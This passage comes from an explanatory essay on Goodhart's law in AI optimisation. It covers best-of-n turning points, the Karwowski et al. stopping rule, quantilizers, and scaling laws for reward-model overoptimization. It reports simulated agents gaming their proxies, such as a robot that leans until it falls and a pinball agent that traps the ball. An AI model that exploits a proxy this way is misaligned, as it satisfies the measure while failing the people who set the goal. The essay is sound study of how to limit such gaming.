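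The satisfaction formula helped to produce this striking collapse. It gives up to 100,000 points for a near-perfect match in a single round and about one point for a miss by one unit, so extreme values were likely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

### Whether harm is the normal outcome

In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth looks for a simple model in which optimising a nearly correct proxy does more harm than leaving things alone, and finds this surprisingly difficult. Adding random noise to the objective is not enough without much stronger assumptions. His example is the old story of Soviet nail factories that had to meet a target for the number of nails and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. The number of nails is a good proxy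 for deciding how many machines to buy, because machines affect value only through that number. It is a bad proxy for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould increases the number of nails but reduces their size.

Even then, optimising the proxy does not always do harm. A factory with a randomly chosen mould is as likely to be making giant nails as tiny ones, and if the nails are too big, a smaller mould improves both their number and their size. Wentworth suggests that proxies do harm in practice because most organisations have already made the improvements that are possible without a trade-off, so raising one measure further must lower another. The first such trade-off may still help. A factory with a culture of needless perfectionism might well benefit from a higher target for the number of nails, and would pass the turning point only later. Spare resources also delayed the turning point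 in Neth's example of happiness and beauty.

Sohl-Dickstein's *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022) is much more pessimistic. His "strong version of Goodhart's law" holds that when people effectively optimise a measure, "the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse", usually much worse than if they had done nothing. This is a bolder claim than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong form, which requires only that further optimisation does harm. His evidence is overfitting, in which a machine-learning model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. He extends the idea by analogy to school tests, cash bonuses for scientific publications and many other cases.

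Overfitting is well studied, and the analogy with it gives good reason to look for a turning point, but it cannot show that one exists in a particular case. Sohl-Dickstein explains that extreme overfitting tends to occur when a model's capacity roughly matches the complexity of its task. A much weaker model cannot exhaust the similarity between proxy and objective, and a much stronger one can fit the training data without doing anything extreme elsewhere. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also note that today's neural networks often perform best when they have far more parameters than they need and fit their training data perfectly. Sohl-Dickstein calls his social examples "possibly facile" and offers no measurements showing that the outcome ended below its starting point.

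### Four possible curves for best-of-n

The possible effects of best-of-n are easier to list, because a larger n only moves probability from answers with a low proxy rank to answers with a high one. The effect on the true objective therefore depends only on how the average quality of answers varies with rank. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n increases, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one peak or trough.

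The four cases are steady gain, gain then loss, loss then gain, and immediate loss. The table gives a simple example of each. Quality lies between 0 and 1 and is piecewise linear as rank goes from 0 to 1.

| How quality changes as proxy rank rises | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Rises up to rank 0.9, then falls | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
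| Falls up to rank 0.9, then rises | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Falls throughout | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Only the second row has the turning point that Goodhart's law warns of. In the third row, a team that measured quality at n = 4 and stopped because it had declined would miss the best results. In both the first and third rows, quality is still rising at the highest ranks. Under the theorem, the behaviour at the two ends of the ranking determines which case applies. A peak requires quality to rise with rank at the bottom and fall with rank at the top.

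The theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded, as ratings on a fixed scale are, and that no two answers tie on the proxy. It also assumes that extra optimisation pressure multiplies an answer's probability by a larger factor the higher the answer ranks on the proxy. Best-of-n meets this condition, and so does the exact solution to maximising a proxy under a KL penalty. A training run only approximates that solution, so the theorem does not guarantee anything about the run's path.

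Khalaf and colleagues claim the result for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its rank is between 0.5 and 0.7 or above 0.99, and 0 otherwise. The expected quality is then 0.21 for one draw, 0.26 for two, 0.12 for ten and 0.40 for fifty, so the curve turns twice. The proof wrongly applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n, the number of draws. The result does hold if average quality changes direction at most once as rank rises. Many proxies may well satisfy this condition, but it is an assumption about the true objective, and anyone who infers from a fall in quality that it will not recover is relying on it.

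A proxy can have a turning point even if it is wrong only about its highest-scoring answers. Khalaf and colleagues scored 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the true score fall as the proxy score rose, but only within the top 5 per cent. With about 50 or more draws, a gentler selection method, which they tuned on true scores with an algorithm called HedgeTune, achieved true scores about 10 per cent higher than best-of-n.

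### How often a fall occurred in simulation

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that the true reward rose and later fell as optimisation of a proxy increased in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 simulated cases. The cases came from decision problems in which an agent moves between states, chooses actions and collects rewards. Some problems were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, some had a cliff to avoid, and others were trees or random networks of up to 512 states. For each problem, the researchers drew two reward functions at random, treated the first as the true objective, and blended it with the second in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy at 27 levels of pressure.

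In these problems, expected reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the possible combinations of frequencies form a many-sided solid. Optimising the proxy moves the agent's behaviour through this solid until it reaches a face, and then along the faces and edges. The true reward can start to fall when the path changes direction. Karwowski and colleagues also used this geometry to design a stopping rule.

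The 19.3 per cent figure is an average over a grid of settings that the researchers chose, so it should not be read as the chance that a real-world proxy has a turning point. A different mix of problem sizes, reward types or blends would have given a different figure. The second reward function was random, so the most distant proxies had little to do with the objective, and no sensible person would have picked them. In practice, people choose proxies that seem to track what matters, which should make harm rarer than in the simulation. But people also exploit proxies, for example by lying about their height, which the simulation did not allow and which should make harm more common. The count also includes falls of any size. And the ten proxies in each run shared one problem and one true objective, so the evidence comes from about 3,000 independent draws, not 30,400.

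The result is evidence against assuming either that there is always a turning point or that there never is. Falls in true reward were common, occurring in one case out of five, even though nobody designed the proxies to fail. In the other cases true reward did not fall, even though Karwowski and colleagues increased the optimisation pressure almost to the maximum, so a policy of always stopping early would often have given up true reward without preventing a fall.

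### Judging the tail before reaching it

Whether a proxy has a turning point depends mostly on its highest-scoring options, and ordinary data contain very few of those. Suppose someone measures the true value of 1,000 random options in the power-law example. About ten will be in the top 1 per cent, where the average gain has fallen from 1.46 to 1.20 standard deviations. With ten options the standard error is about 0.2, so a drop of that size could easily be chance. The top 0.1 per cent, where the gain has halved, will contain about one option. Extrapolating from a curve fitted to the other 990 does not help much, because light and heavy tails can look alike over the range those options cover.

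In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can characterise the errors in the objectives of general-purpose AI systems well enough to locate the breaking point in advance. Since the conditions for a benign outcome are narrow, they consider strong Goodhart the plausible default and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. But failing to show that errors are light-tailed does not show that they are heavy-tailed. Like the head teacher, the developer still has a probability p that more evidence of the same kind will not change. Their argument is more persuasive for irreversible harm, since even a modest chance of it may justify stopping.

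Where measurement fails, knowledge of how the proxy works may still help. Thomas and Kwa advise anyone who plans to select on a flawed evaluation to have a reason for thinking that its errors are light-tailed, that training will behave differently from selection, or that the dependence between error and quality works in their favour. One commenter replied that, since independence is so implausible, this reduces in practice to having a story for why the training method, the dependence or both will help. More specific questions may be easier to answer:

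- Can a single mistake produce a very high score? Errors that add up from many small, unrelated causes tend towards a bell curve. If one software bug or one fooled judge can lift a bad answer to the top, the proxy has no such protection.
- Is there a limit on the error, and not just on the score? A rating out of ten looks safely bounded, but an answer that scores ten may still do unlimited damage.
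- Which are more common, outstanding options or outstanding errors? Hard selection suits a field in which a few options are far better than all the others. It is riskier when the options are much alike and the scores are not.
- Does the error grow with something that optimisation also increases, such as length, complexity or persuasiveness?
- Are there still improvements that cost nothing? A factory that has not yet fixed its obvious faults can usually push a crude target for a while. One that is already well run will soon be trading one good thing for another.
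- Will acting on the proxy change the people or the data behind it? If so, tests on past data may miss most of the error, as they would have for the simulated recommender.

People who select among existing options can also generate thousands of answers, score them all, and examine the few with the highest scores before using any. A central bank choosing a monetary target cannot do this, because it can observe how firms respond to a policy only by adopting it.

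## Setting the limit in advance from a bound on the proxy's error

Sometimes we can't measure the true objective during optimisation, but we know beforehand roughly how wrong the proxy can be. We can then use that knowledge to set a limit on the optimisation before it starts.

No limit is needed if the proxy's error is known to be small enough for every option. Suppose a school knows that exam marks never differ from pupils' understanding by more than 5 points, whatever teaching plan it adopts. The plan that produces the most understanding then earns a mark at most 5 points below that understanding. The plan with the highest mark scores at least as well, and the understanding it produces is at most 5 points below its mark. A school that maximises marks therefore gets within 10 points of the best possible understanding.

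Few proxies come with a guarantee like that. More often, someone might be able to bound the proxy's general direction or its average error over ordinary behaviour, and each bound leads to a different kind of limit.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues designed their stopping rule for the kind of decision problem they used in their simulations. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates measure how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, the many-sided solid described earlier. Its corners represent policies that never choose at random. With ten states and two actions, the polytope has ten dimensions and up to 1,024 corners.

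A reward function is a list of the same length, with one number for each action in each state. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the policy's expected reward. Expected reward therefore rises fastest in the same direction, and at the same rate, everywhere in the polytope. Part of the reward list may point out of the space that the polytope occupies. No policy can change what that part contributes to expected reward, so the researchers remove it by projection. θ is the angle between the projected proxy and the projected true reward. If θ is zero, the two rank all policies identically.

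Optimisation starts at a policy that picks actions at random and moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as θ is below 90°. The true reward can start to fall only after the path reaches the first face, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero and the path has to bend. Each bend turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy gains less per unit of movement.

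### When to stop

The proxy's gain per unit of movement depends on how far the path has turned from the proxy's direction. If the angle between them is α, the gain is cos α times the length of the projected proxy vector. The true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, so in the worst case it is at an angle of α + θ to the path, and it starts to fall once α + θ exceeds 90°. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as the next step's proxy gain per unit of movement would be less than sin θ times the length of the projected proxy vector. Karwowski and colleagues prove that no true reward within θ of the proxy can fall while the gain is above this threshold, and that at least one falls when the gain is below it.

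Suppose the projected vector has length 1, θ is at most 30°, and three successive steps would raise the proxy by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.45 per unit of movement. Under the rule, the optimiser takes the first two steps and stops before the third, because 0.45 is less than sin 30°, which is 0.5. The table shows how each step could change a true reward whose vector also has length 1.

| Step | Proxy gain | Angle between path and proxy | True gain, worst case | True gain, best case |
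|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0° | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 37° | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 63° | −0.06 | 0.84 |

(The inequality in the paper's pseudocode appears to be reversed. Read literally, it would normally stop the agent before its first step. The version here follows the paper's corollary and proof.)

The third step could lose 0.06 or gain as much as 0.84. If the true reward is exactly 30° from the proxy and every such direction is equally likely, the step gains 0.39 on average. In a polytope with ten dimensions, the step would lose reward in only about one in 2,000 of those directions, but the rule forgoes the whole step to avoid that possible loss.

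A limit set this way also protects only the average true reward. A policy whose optimisation stops this early still chooses many of its actions at random, so a single run can turn out badly even though the average has not fallen.

### What the rule cost in simulation

Karwowski and colleagues tried the rule on the same simulated cases, where optimising about a fifth of the proxies had made the true reward rise and then fall. With the rule in place, the true reward never fell. But compared with optimising the proxy fully, stopping early reduced the true reward by an average of about 10 per cent in random networks, 20 per cent in trees, 30 per cent in ordinary grids, and 44 per cent in grids with a cliff. The loss varied widely, from almost nothing in half of the random networks to more than 70 per cent in a quarter of the grids with a cliff.

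A rule this cautious could not have avoided most of the loss, because in four cases out of five there was no fall to prevent. Even where there was one, stopping early did not always help. A line fitted to those cases implies that it helped only when full optimisation would have caused a fall of more than about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies. The line fits loosely, but most falls were much smaller than that. The rule makes sense where a fall would be far worse than a missed gain, and its designers recommend it only for such cases.

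They also derive a less wasteful way to use the same bound. A stopping rule can only pick a point on one path, but the policy with the best worst case may lie elsewhere in the polytope. An optimiser can find that policy by maximising the proxy minus a penalty for each unit the policy's point lies to the side of the proxy's direction. The penalty per unit is tan θ times the value of a unit in the proxy's direction, or 0.58 times for an angle of 30°. The experiments did not test this method.

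### Whether anyone could know the angle

In the simulations, the researchers had generated both rewards and could calculate the angle between them. A developer with a real objective would have to estimate it, and the stopping point depends heavily on the estimate. With the gains in the table, a bound below 27° would allow all three steps, while one above 53° would allow only the first. Setting the bound too high is safe but stops optimisation earlier than necessary, whereas setting it too low can be as harmful as having no rule. If a developer assumes 25° and the real angle is 40°, the third step can lower the true reward by 0.23 per unit of movement, while the developer sees only that the proxy is still rising.

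John Wentworth, who described the nail factories, objected that the method assumes away the real problem, which he sees as proxies that stop approximating the objective at all once behaviour enters a new regime. For example, a bounty on dead snakes works while people catch wild snakes but fails completely once they start farming them. If a proxy really were approximately right everywhere, maximising it would do little harm, as with the school whose marks are never off by more than 5 points.

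One of the rule's designers replied that the angle does cover such failures, because it gives every state and action equal weight, including those the agent hardly ever visits. Suppose two rewards each assign +1 or −1 to 100 combinations of state and action. They agree on the 90 that arise in normal behaviour and disagree on the other 10. The angle between them, ignoring the projection, is 37°, but it would be zero if measured only on normal behaviour. Wentworth's objection therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it does show why the bound is so hard to obtain, since the developer of a snake bounty would have to think of snake farms beforehand to set θ.

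Another reader thought the rule would stop too early to be useful. In this reader's example, an agent plays the video game Mario with a proxy that rewards moving right, but the true objective might be to fall into a pit. At first, moving right makes a fall more likely than pressing buttons at random would, but a better player jumps over the pit. To protect every objective its first steps improved, the agent would have to stop before the first obstacle. Someone replied, correctly, that a bound on the angle excludes objectives as perverse as falling into the pit, but added that how to find such a bound was a big question, and did not think highly of any existing ideas.

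The method also takes a lot of computation. The number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states, so the researchers could not calculate the path exactly and approximated it with ordinary training methods. A language model's states would be all the texts it might have written so far, which are too many to list. Critics have also doubted that language models learn by moving through a polytope in anything like this way. A path that turns back towards the proxy would not break the guarantee, but it could make the rule stop at a poor point.

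Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned proxy, or from a costly but trustworthy evaluation such as expert judgement. In the second case, they propose alternating between training and measurement. The developer trains until the next step might harm some objective within the bound, then collects more evaluations, uses them to improve the proxy and tighten the bound, and resumes training. If each round brings the angle closer to zero, the procedure ends at the best policy for the true objective. A developer can therefore use the rule to decide when to measure again, which may be more useful than using it to decide when to stop for good.

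### Choosing at random from the best ordinary options

A school that cannot foresee every way of gaming an exam could collect 1,000 teaching plans that ordinary teachers use, rank them by the marks they are likely to produce, and pick one at random from the top 100. Jessica Taylor, at MIRI, developed the idea of an agent that chooses this way, called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The designer picks a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and a fraction q. The agent takes a random action from the top fraction q of that distribution, ranked by the proxy.

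The safety guarantee holds because restricting the choice to a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of any action, and therefore any expected harm, by at most 1/q. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, an agent with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 100. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the disaster is or how the proxy might lead to it.

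No other method can achieve a higher proxy score with the same guarantee. If an agent takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, the guarantee would fail if all the cost lay in that action. The agent therefore scores highest within the limit by taking the top-scoring actions 1/q times as often as the base distribution does and never taking the rest. *Explained simply quantilizers* presents this result as more important than the idea of staying close to a safe policy, which developers already do when they penalise KL divergence.

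A KL limit is much weaker than a quantilizer's limit, because it restricts only the average logarithm of the ratio between the optimised and base probabilities. Suppose an action has a base probability of one in 10⁴⁰, and the optimised system takes it 1 per cent of the time but otherwise follows the base distribution. The KL divergence is only about 0.9 nats, less than for best-of-10 sampling. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would take that action at most once in 10³⁸ decisions. This helps explain why Kwa and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave no assurance against heavy-tailed errors.

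Best-of-n has the stronger kind of guarantee, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. The expected harm from best-of-100, however harm is measured, is therefore at most 100 times that of sampling once from the same model. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same bound, but its answers rank slightly higher on the proxy, with an average rank of 0.995 against 0.990. Keeping n modest therefore gives a team some protection, provided that the model it samples from is already safe.

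### Choosing the fraction

The designer can use a bound on the proxy's error to choose q. Let k be the average amount by which the proxy overstates the true value of ordinary options, counting any option that it understates as zero. Choosing from the top fraction q can raise that average to at most k/q. The average true value of the choice is therefore at least its average proxy score minus k/q, and the designer can pick the q that makes this guarantee highest. If even the highest guarantee is below zero, it is better to do nothing. *Another view of quantilizers* shows that quantilizing is the best response if an adversary picks the true objective subject to this kind of bound on the proxy's error.

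If ordinary options have proxy scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, the top fraction q averages 100 − 50q. The guarantee is then 100 − 50q − k/q, which is highest when q is the square root of k/50. The last column of the table shows what happens to a team that chose q = 0.1 because it believed k was 0.5.

| Average overstatement k | Best q | Guarantee at the best q | Guarantee at q = 1 (no selection) | Guarantee at q = 0.1 |
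|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 90 | 49.5 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 80 | 48 | 75 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 60 | 42 | 15 |
| 32 | 0.8 | 20 | 18 | −225 |

If k is actually 8, the team's guarantee is lower than it would be if the team had picked an ordinary option at random. These are worst cases, in which all the overstatement is among the top-scoring tenth, so the actual result may be much better. But the team would need a reason other than the bound to expect that.

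This bound is much easier to obtain than the angle, because it concerns only ordinary options, which people can sample. It also largely answers Wentworth's objection, because the bound can hold even if the proxy fails completely in some new regime, as long as ordinary behaviour seldom enters that regime. However, the agent can never move far from what people already do, and it will not find a brilliant plan if the base distribution contains none.

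Jeremy Gillen proposed setting q from a *generalisation bound*, a limit on a learned model's average error on new cases of the kind it was trained on. The simplest way to get one is to test the model on data held back from training. In the example, experts might evaluate 1,000 ordinary options and find an average overstatement of 0.4. If no single overstatement can exceed 100 points, Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing beyond that range, puts k below 4.3 with 95 per cent confidence. The team should then set q at about 0.29, which gives a guarantee of 71. With 100,000 evaluations and the same average, k would be below 0.79, q would fall to 0.13, and the guarantee would rise to 87. More evidence about the proxy justifies more optimisation, and the team can gather all of it before the run begins.

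Gillen's own version replaces the single proxy score with a probability distribution over each policy's possible value, and limits how improbable the true value can be, on average, under that distribution. When the estimates for the highest-scoring options are very noisy, the best policy sometimes excludes those options as well as the lowest-scoring ones. One reader warned that developers will always be tempted to allow slightly more optimisation, and will notice only after they have gone too far. Gillen agreed, but hoped that a value of q derived from theory would be less tempting to adjust than one chosen by hand.

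A loose bound is also a problem. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16 per cent on the error of a program that reads handwritten digits, but the actual error was about 1.8 per cent. A bound nine times too high would triple q in the example.

Rare, enormous errors are a greater danger, and the calculation above excluded them by assuming that no overstatement exceeds 100 points. Without that assumption, one option in a million might be overstated by 10 million points, perhaps because it does serious harm that the proxy ignores. That option alone adds 10 to k, and the team would miss it 99.9% of the time if it evaluated 1,000 options. The team can't rule out such errors from any sample without an assumption about the tail of the error distribution. So although it no longer needs a metric that shows the turning point, it still needs to know how bad the worst ordinary options can be.

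### When ordinary behaviour is a poor guide

The definition of k counts the error as zero when the proxy understates an option's value, so hidden gains can't offset hidden losses. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers the case where only the net average error is known, so they can. Suppose half of ordinary actions do 1,000 points of unseen good and the other half 1,000 points of unseen harm. The net error is zero, but selecting on the proxy might pick only harmful actions. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, the only strategy with any guarantee is to imitate the base distribution exactly. If hidden gains are limited, quantilizing has the best guarantee. If only the losses are limited, the best guarantee comes from either full optimisation or pure imitation, depending on the size of the limits.

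*When to use quantilization* considers which of these cases is realistic. It argues that both gains and losses are likely to be practically unlimited for a fully general, autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have distant, unintended effects. Quantilizing suits narrower tasks, where doing moderately better than a human demonstrator is enough and the demonstrators do not make the mistakes that the proxy fails to account for.

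Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training them on the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, but the real aim was to hop forward without falling. A system that maximised the proxy leaned until it fell over. In another, the proxy was the score in a pinball game, and the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. In the third, a car was supposed to reach a finishing line but was rewarded for being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill.

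The quantilizers beat the maximiser on all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, and that guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, which a network trained on demonstrations only approximates. A shortage of data may also have contributed to the pinball result, since the top 1 per cent of the 380 pinball games is about four games, compared with 38 demonstrations for the robot. With five training runs per method, the experiment gives some reason to prefer quantilizing to maximising, but little to prefer it to imitation.

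Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a school normally cancels a history lesson in one week out of ten to make room for exam practice. If it quantilizes each week's timetable separately with q = 0.1, it may cancel history every week. Each weekly choice is at most ten times as likely as usual, but a sequence of 40 such choices can be up to 10⁴⁰ times as likely. If the harm adds up from week to week, the total is still at most ten times the usual amount. But if pupils recover easily from a missed lesson and not from a missed year, the weekly guarantee gives no useful protection. Quantilizing the whole year's timetable at once would restore the guarantee, but the school would then have to choose among complete plans, which are harder to generate and compare. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for multi-step decisions, but it generalises the case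 in which the harms from separate decisions are independent.

Building a quantilizer for anything complicated is also difficult. Drawing options and scoring them works when q is 0.01, but when q is one in a million, finding a single acceptable option takes a million draws on average. According to a reply in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

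People may also change their behaviour once they learn the rule. A reader of *When to use quantilization* suggested paying teachers a fixed bonus if their pupils' marks pass a threshold, instead of paying more for every extra mark. Good teachers would expect to earn the bonus without drilling, so they would have no reason to drill if they cared about their pupils. The reply was that nobody had yet shown that false performance would stay bounded, since every teacher might exploit the marks as far as possible. Even if a school measured k accurately among this year's teachers, the figure might no longer apply once the school announced the threshold.

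## Estimating the turning point from earlier runs or a sample of true outcomes

A school that cannot bound the errors in its exam marks may have other evidence of when to stop drilling. A neighbouring school may have run the same drilling programme for a year, tested its pupils' understanding every month, and found that it peaked in March. Or the school may be able to give one proper test to a sample of pupils who have had different amounts of drilling. In machine learning, the equivalents are earlier training runs that continued past the turning point, and a batch of answers that people have graded carefully. Either can give a useful estimate of the turning point, but only if the next run resembles the runs that produced the evidence.

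### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure the whole curve, including the fall, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This required far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

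They optimised the proxies in two ways. One was best-of-n. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and scaled the gold reward so that the starting model averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
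- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward, α describes how fast it rises at first, and β describes how quickly the gains diminish. Both α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold reward fell.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the curve up to n = 60,000. This sixtyfold increase in n raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation is much shorter in d than in n.

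### From the curve to a stopping point

For best-of-n, the gain is αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at the turning point, d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β).

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the turning point is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147, and the gain there is one standard deviation. The table shows what happens if a team knows α but misjudges β.

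| Believed β | Chosen d | KL (nats) | n | Actual gain | Share of the peak lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.25 (correct) | 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 0.125 | 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 | 100% |

If the true β is r times the believed one, the team loses a share (r − 1)² of the peak gain. Small errors therefore lose little, but a large overestimate of β loses much less than an underestimate by the same factor. A team that believes β is twice its true value loses a quarter of the peak gain, while a team that believes it is half its true value loses all of it. With best-of-n, the second team would probably run out of money before that happened, because it would have to draw 24 million answers to each question.

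Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The turning point is also more sensitive to β, because it lies at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the turning point is at d = 2.7. A team that believes β is 0.4 would train until d = 4.5, about 65 per cent longer, and lose 18 per cent of the peak gain, three times the loss from the same proportional mistake with best-of-n. A team that believes β is 0.25 would aim for d = 20, far beyond the point where, according to the formula, the model becomes worse than it was at the start.

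The team has to estimate α and β from measurements. For best-of-n, dividing the gain by d gives the straight line α − βd, so two measurements are enough in principle. In the example, the team might measure gains of 0.75 at d = 1 (about 6 draws) and 0.94 at d = 1.5 (about 25 draws). If each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.03, the estimated best n will fall between 50 and 1,700 roughly two times in three. Although this range is wide, stopping anywhere within it loses at most about 7 per cent of the peak gain. About one time in fifty, however, the team would choose a point where the whole gain has been lost, or find no turning point.

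The choice of formula can matter more than this measurement error. The reinforcement-learning formula can fit the same two measurements, both taken well before the peak, but it then peaks at d = 4.2 instead of 2. At d = 4.2, the other formula gives a gain slightly below zero. A third measurement at n = 1,000 would show which formula fits, because the reinforcement-learning formula gives a gain of 1.16 there and the other gives 0.95.

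The same ambiguity arises with real data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. They used models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, which has the best-of-n shape. Most of the loosely constrained runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the training data. The researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints in each run, so some peaks may have come earlier.

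### How much more pressure extra data can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues observed this but found no clean formula for it. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the optimiser chooses an answer after seeing M pairwise comparisons. They prove that the expected gain cannot exceed either σ√(2K), where K is the permitted KL divergence, or σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Apart from constants, the achievable gain grows as √(min(log M, K)), so they recommend setting K at around log(pM).

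Nobody knows p, so this does not give K directly, but p cancels when a team compares two dataset sizes. Ten times as many comparisons add 2.3 to log(pM), in nats, which with best-of-n corresponds to about ten times as many draws. A team that found its turning point at n = 147 with 10,000 comparisons might therefore try about 1,500 draws with 100,000. That figure is optimistic, because the selection method proven to work relies on log(p√(2M)), which grows half as fast and would support only about 470 draws.

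To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used gold reward to find the best n for each, and plotted the gain at that peak against √log M. The fit had an R² between 0.95 and 0.99 in all ten settings, which covered three proxy sizes, clean and noisy labels, and two selection methods. A formula using log M without the square root fit almost as well, and for the smallest proxies the difference was not statistically significant.

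These fits describe the height of the peak but do not test whether its location moves with log M, which a team choosing n needs to know. The theory does not settle this either, because it assumes an ideal proxy that equals the expected quality of each answer given the comparisons. With that proxy, the true gain levels off as K increases but never falls. The law is good evidence that extra data allows more optimisation, but weaker evidence about where the true gain starts to fall.

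### Finding the threshold from graded answers

If people can grade a sample of answers, the team does not need a formula for the curve. HedgeTune, the algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, needs only a proxy score and a true score for each answer. It converts the proxy scores to ranks from 0 to 1. Best-of-n gives an answer at rank u a weight of n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the team can calculate the expected true score for every n by reweighting the same graded answers.

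Raising n slightly adds weight to answers above rank exp(−1/n) and removes it from those below. This threshold is 0.905 for n = 10 and 0.990 for n = 100. HedgeTune searches for the n at which the gain from one side offsets the loss from the other. In the earlier example, where quality rose up to rank 0.9 and then fell, that n is 4. It is guaranteed to be the best n only if average quality changes direction at most once as rank rises, a condition the single-extremum theorem also requires.

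Khalaf and colleagues tried this on small proxy models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. When the gold reward rose and then fell, they could find the threshold. When the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best choice was not to optimise. But they had gold scores for 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and few teams could get people to grade that many. With n = 100, the top 1 per cent of answers by proxy score carry 63 per cent of the weight. A random sample contains few of these, so it makes sense to spend most of the grading budget on answers with high proxy scores.

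*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a limit chosen this way still helps on new questions. The researchers used public data containing language models' answers to questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming. Every question had 32 answers, each already marked correct or incorrect. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, which gave 65 combinations of task and reward model. On half of the questions, the researchers checked whether the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were correct less often than the average answer. If so, they chose a lower n and tested it on the other half.

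The top answers were worse than average in six of the 65 combinations, all in programming. In those six, the lower n raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points over best-of-32. Only one combination showed a clear rise and fall, with a peak at n = 2. In three others, accuracy fell from the first extra draw, with losses reaching 8 to 17 points. An ordinary measure of how well a reward model ranks answers predicted almost as well which combinations would benefit from a limit, but it does not give a value for n.

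A threshold that suits the average question may also be wrong for individual questions. In an example from Gao and colleagues, best-of-10 answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" with "A sponge". With 100 draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was about a tornado, and its gold score was below the starting average. With 30,000 draws, the top answer by proxy score was about a pothole, and it had the highest gold score of all. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) found that one reward model's scores were negatively correlated with quality for 46 per cent of requests for the title of an academic paper, so any search was likely to do harm on those requests.

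Zhang and He also forecast best-of-n curves up to n = 30 from four measured quantities: the share of users for whom the reward model was nearly useless, the share of requests with a negative correlation, the average correlation among those requests, and the average correlation among the rest. They measured quality as overlap with what the user had actually written, and the forecasts were within 3 per cent of the observed scores on average. Because the formula makes the gain proportional to √log n, a forecast curve can only rise throughout or fall throughout, so a team can use it to decide whether to search but not when to stop.

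### Selecting less sharply

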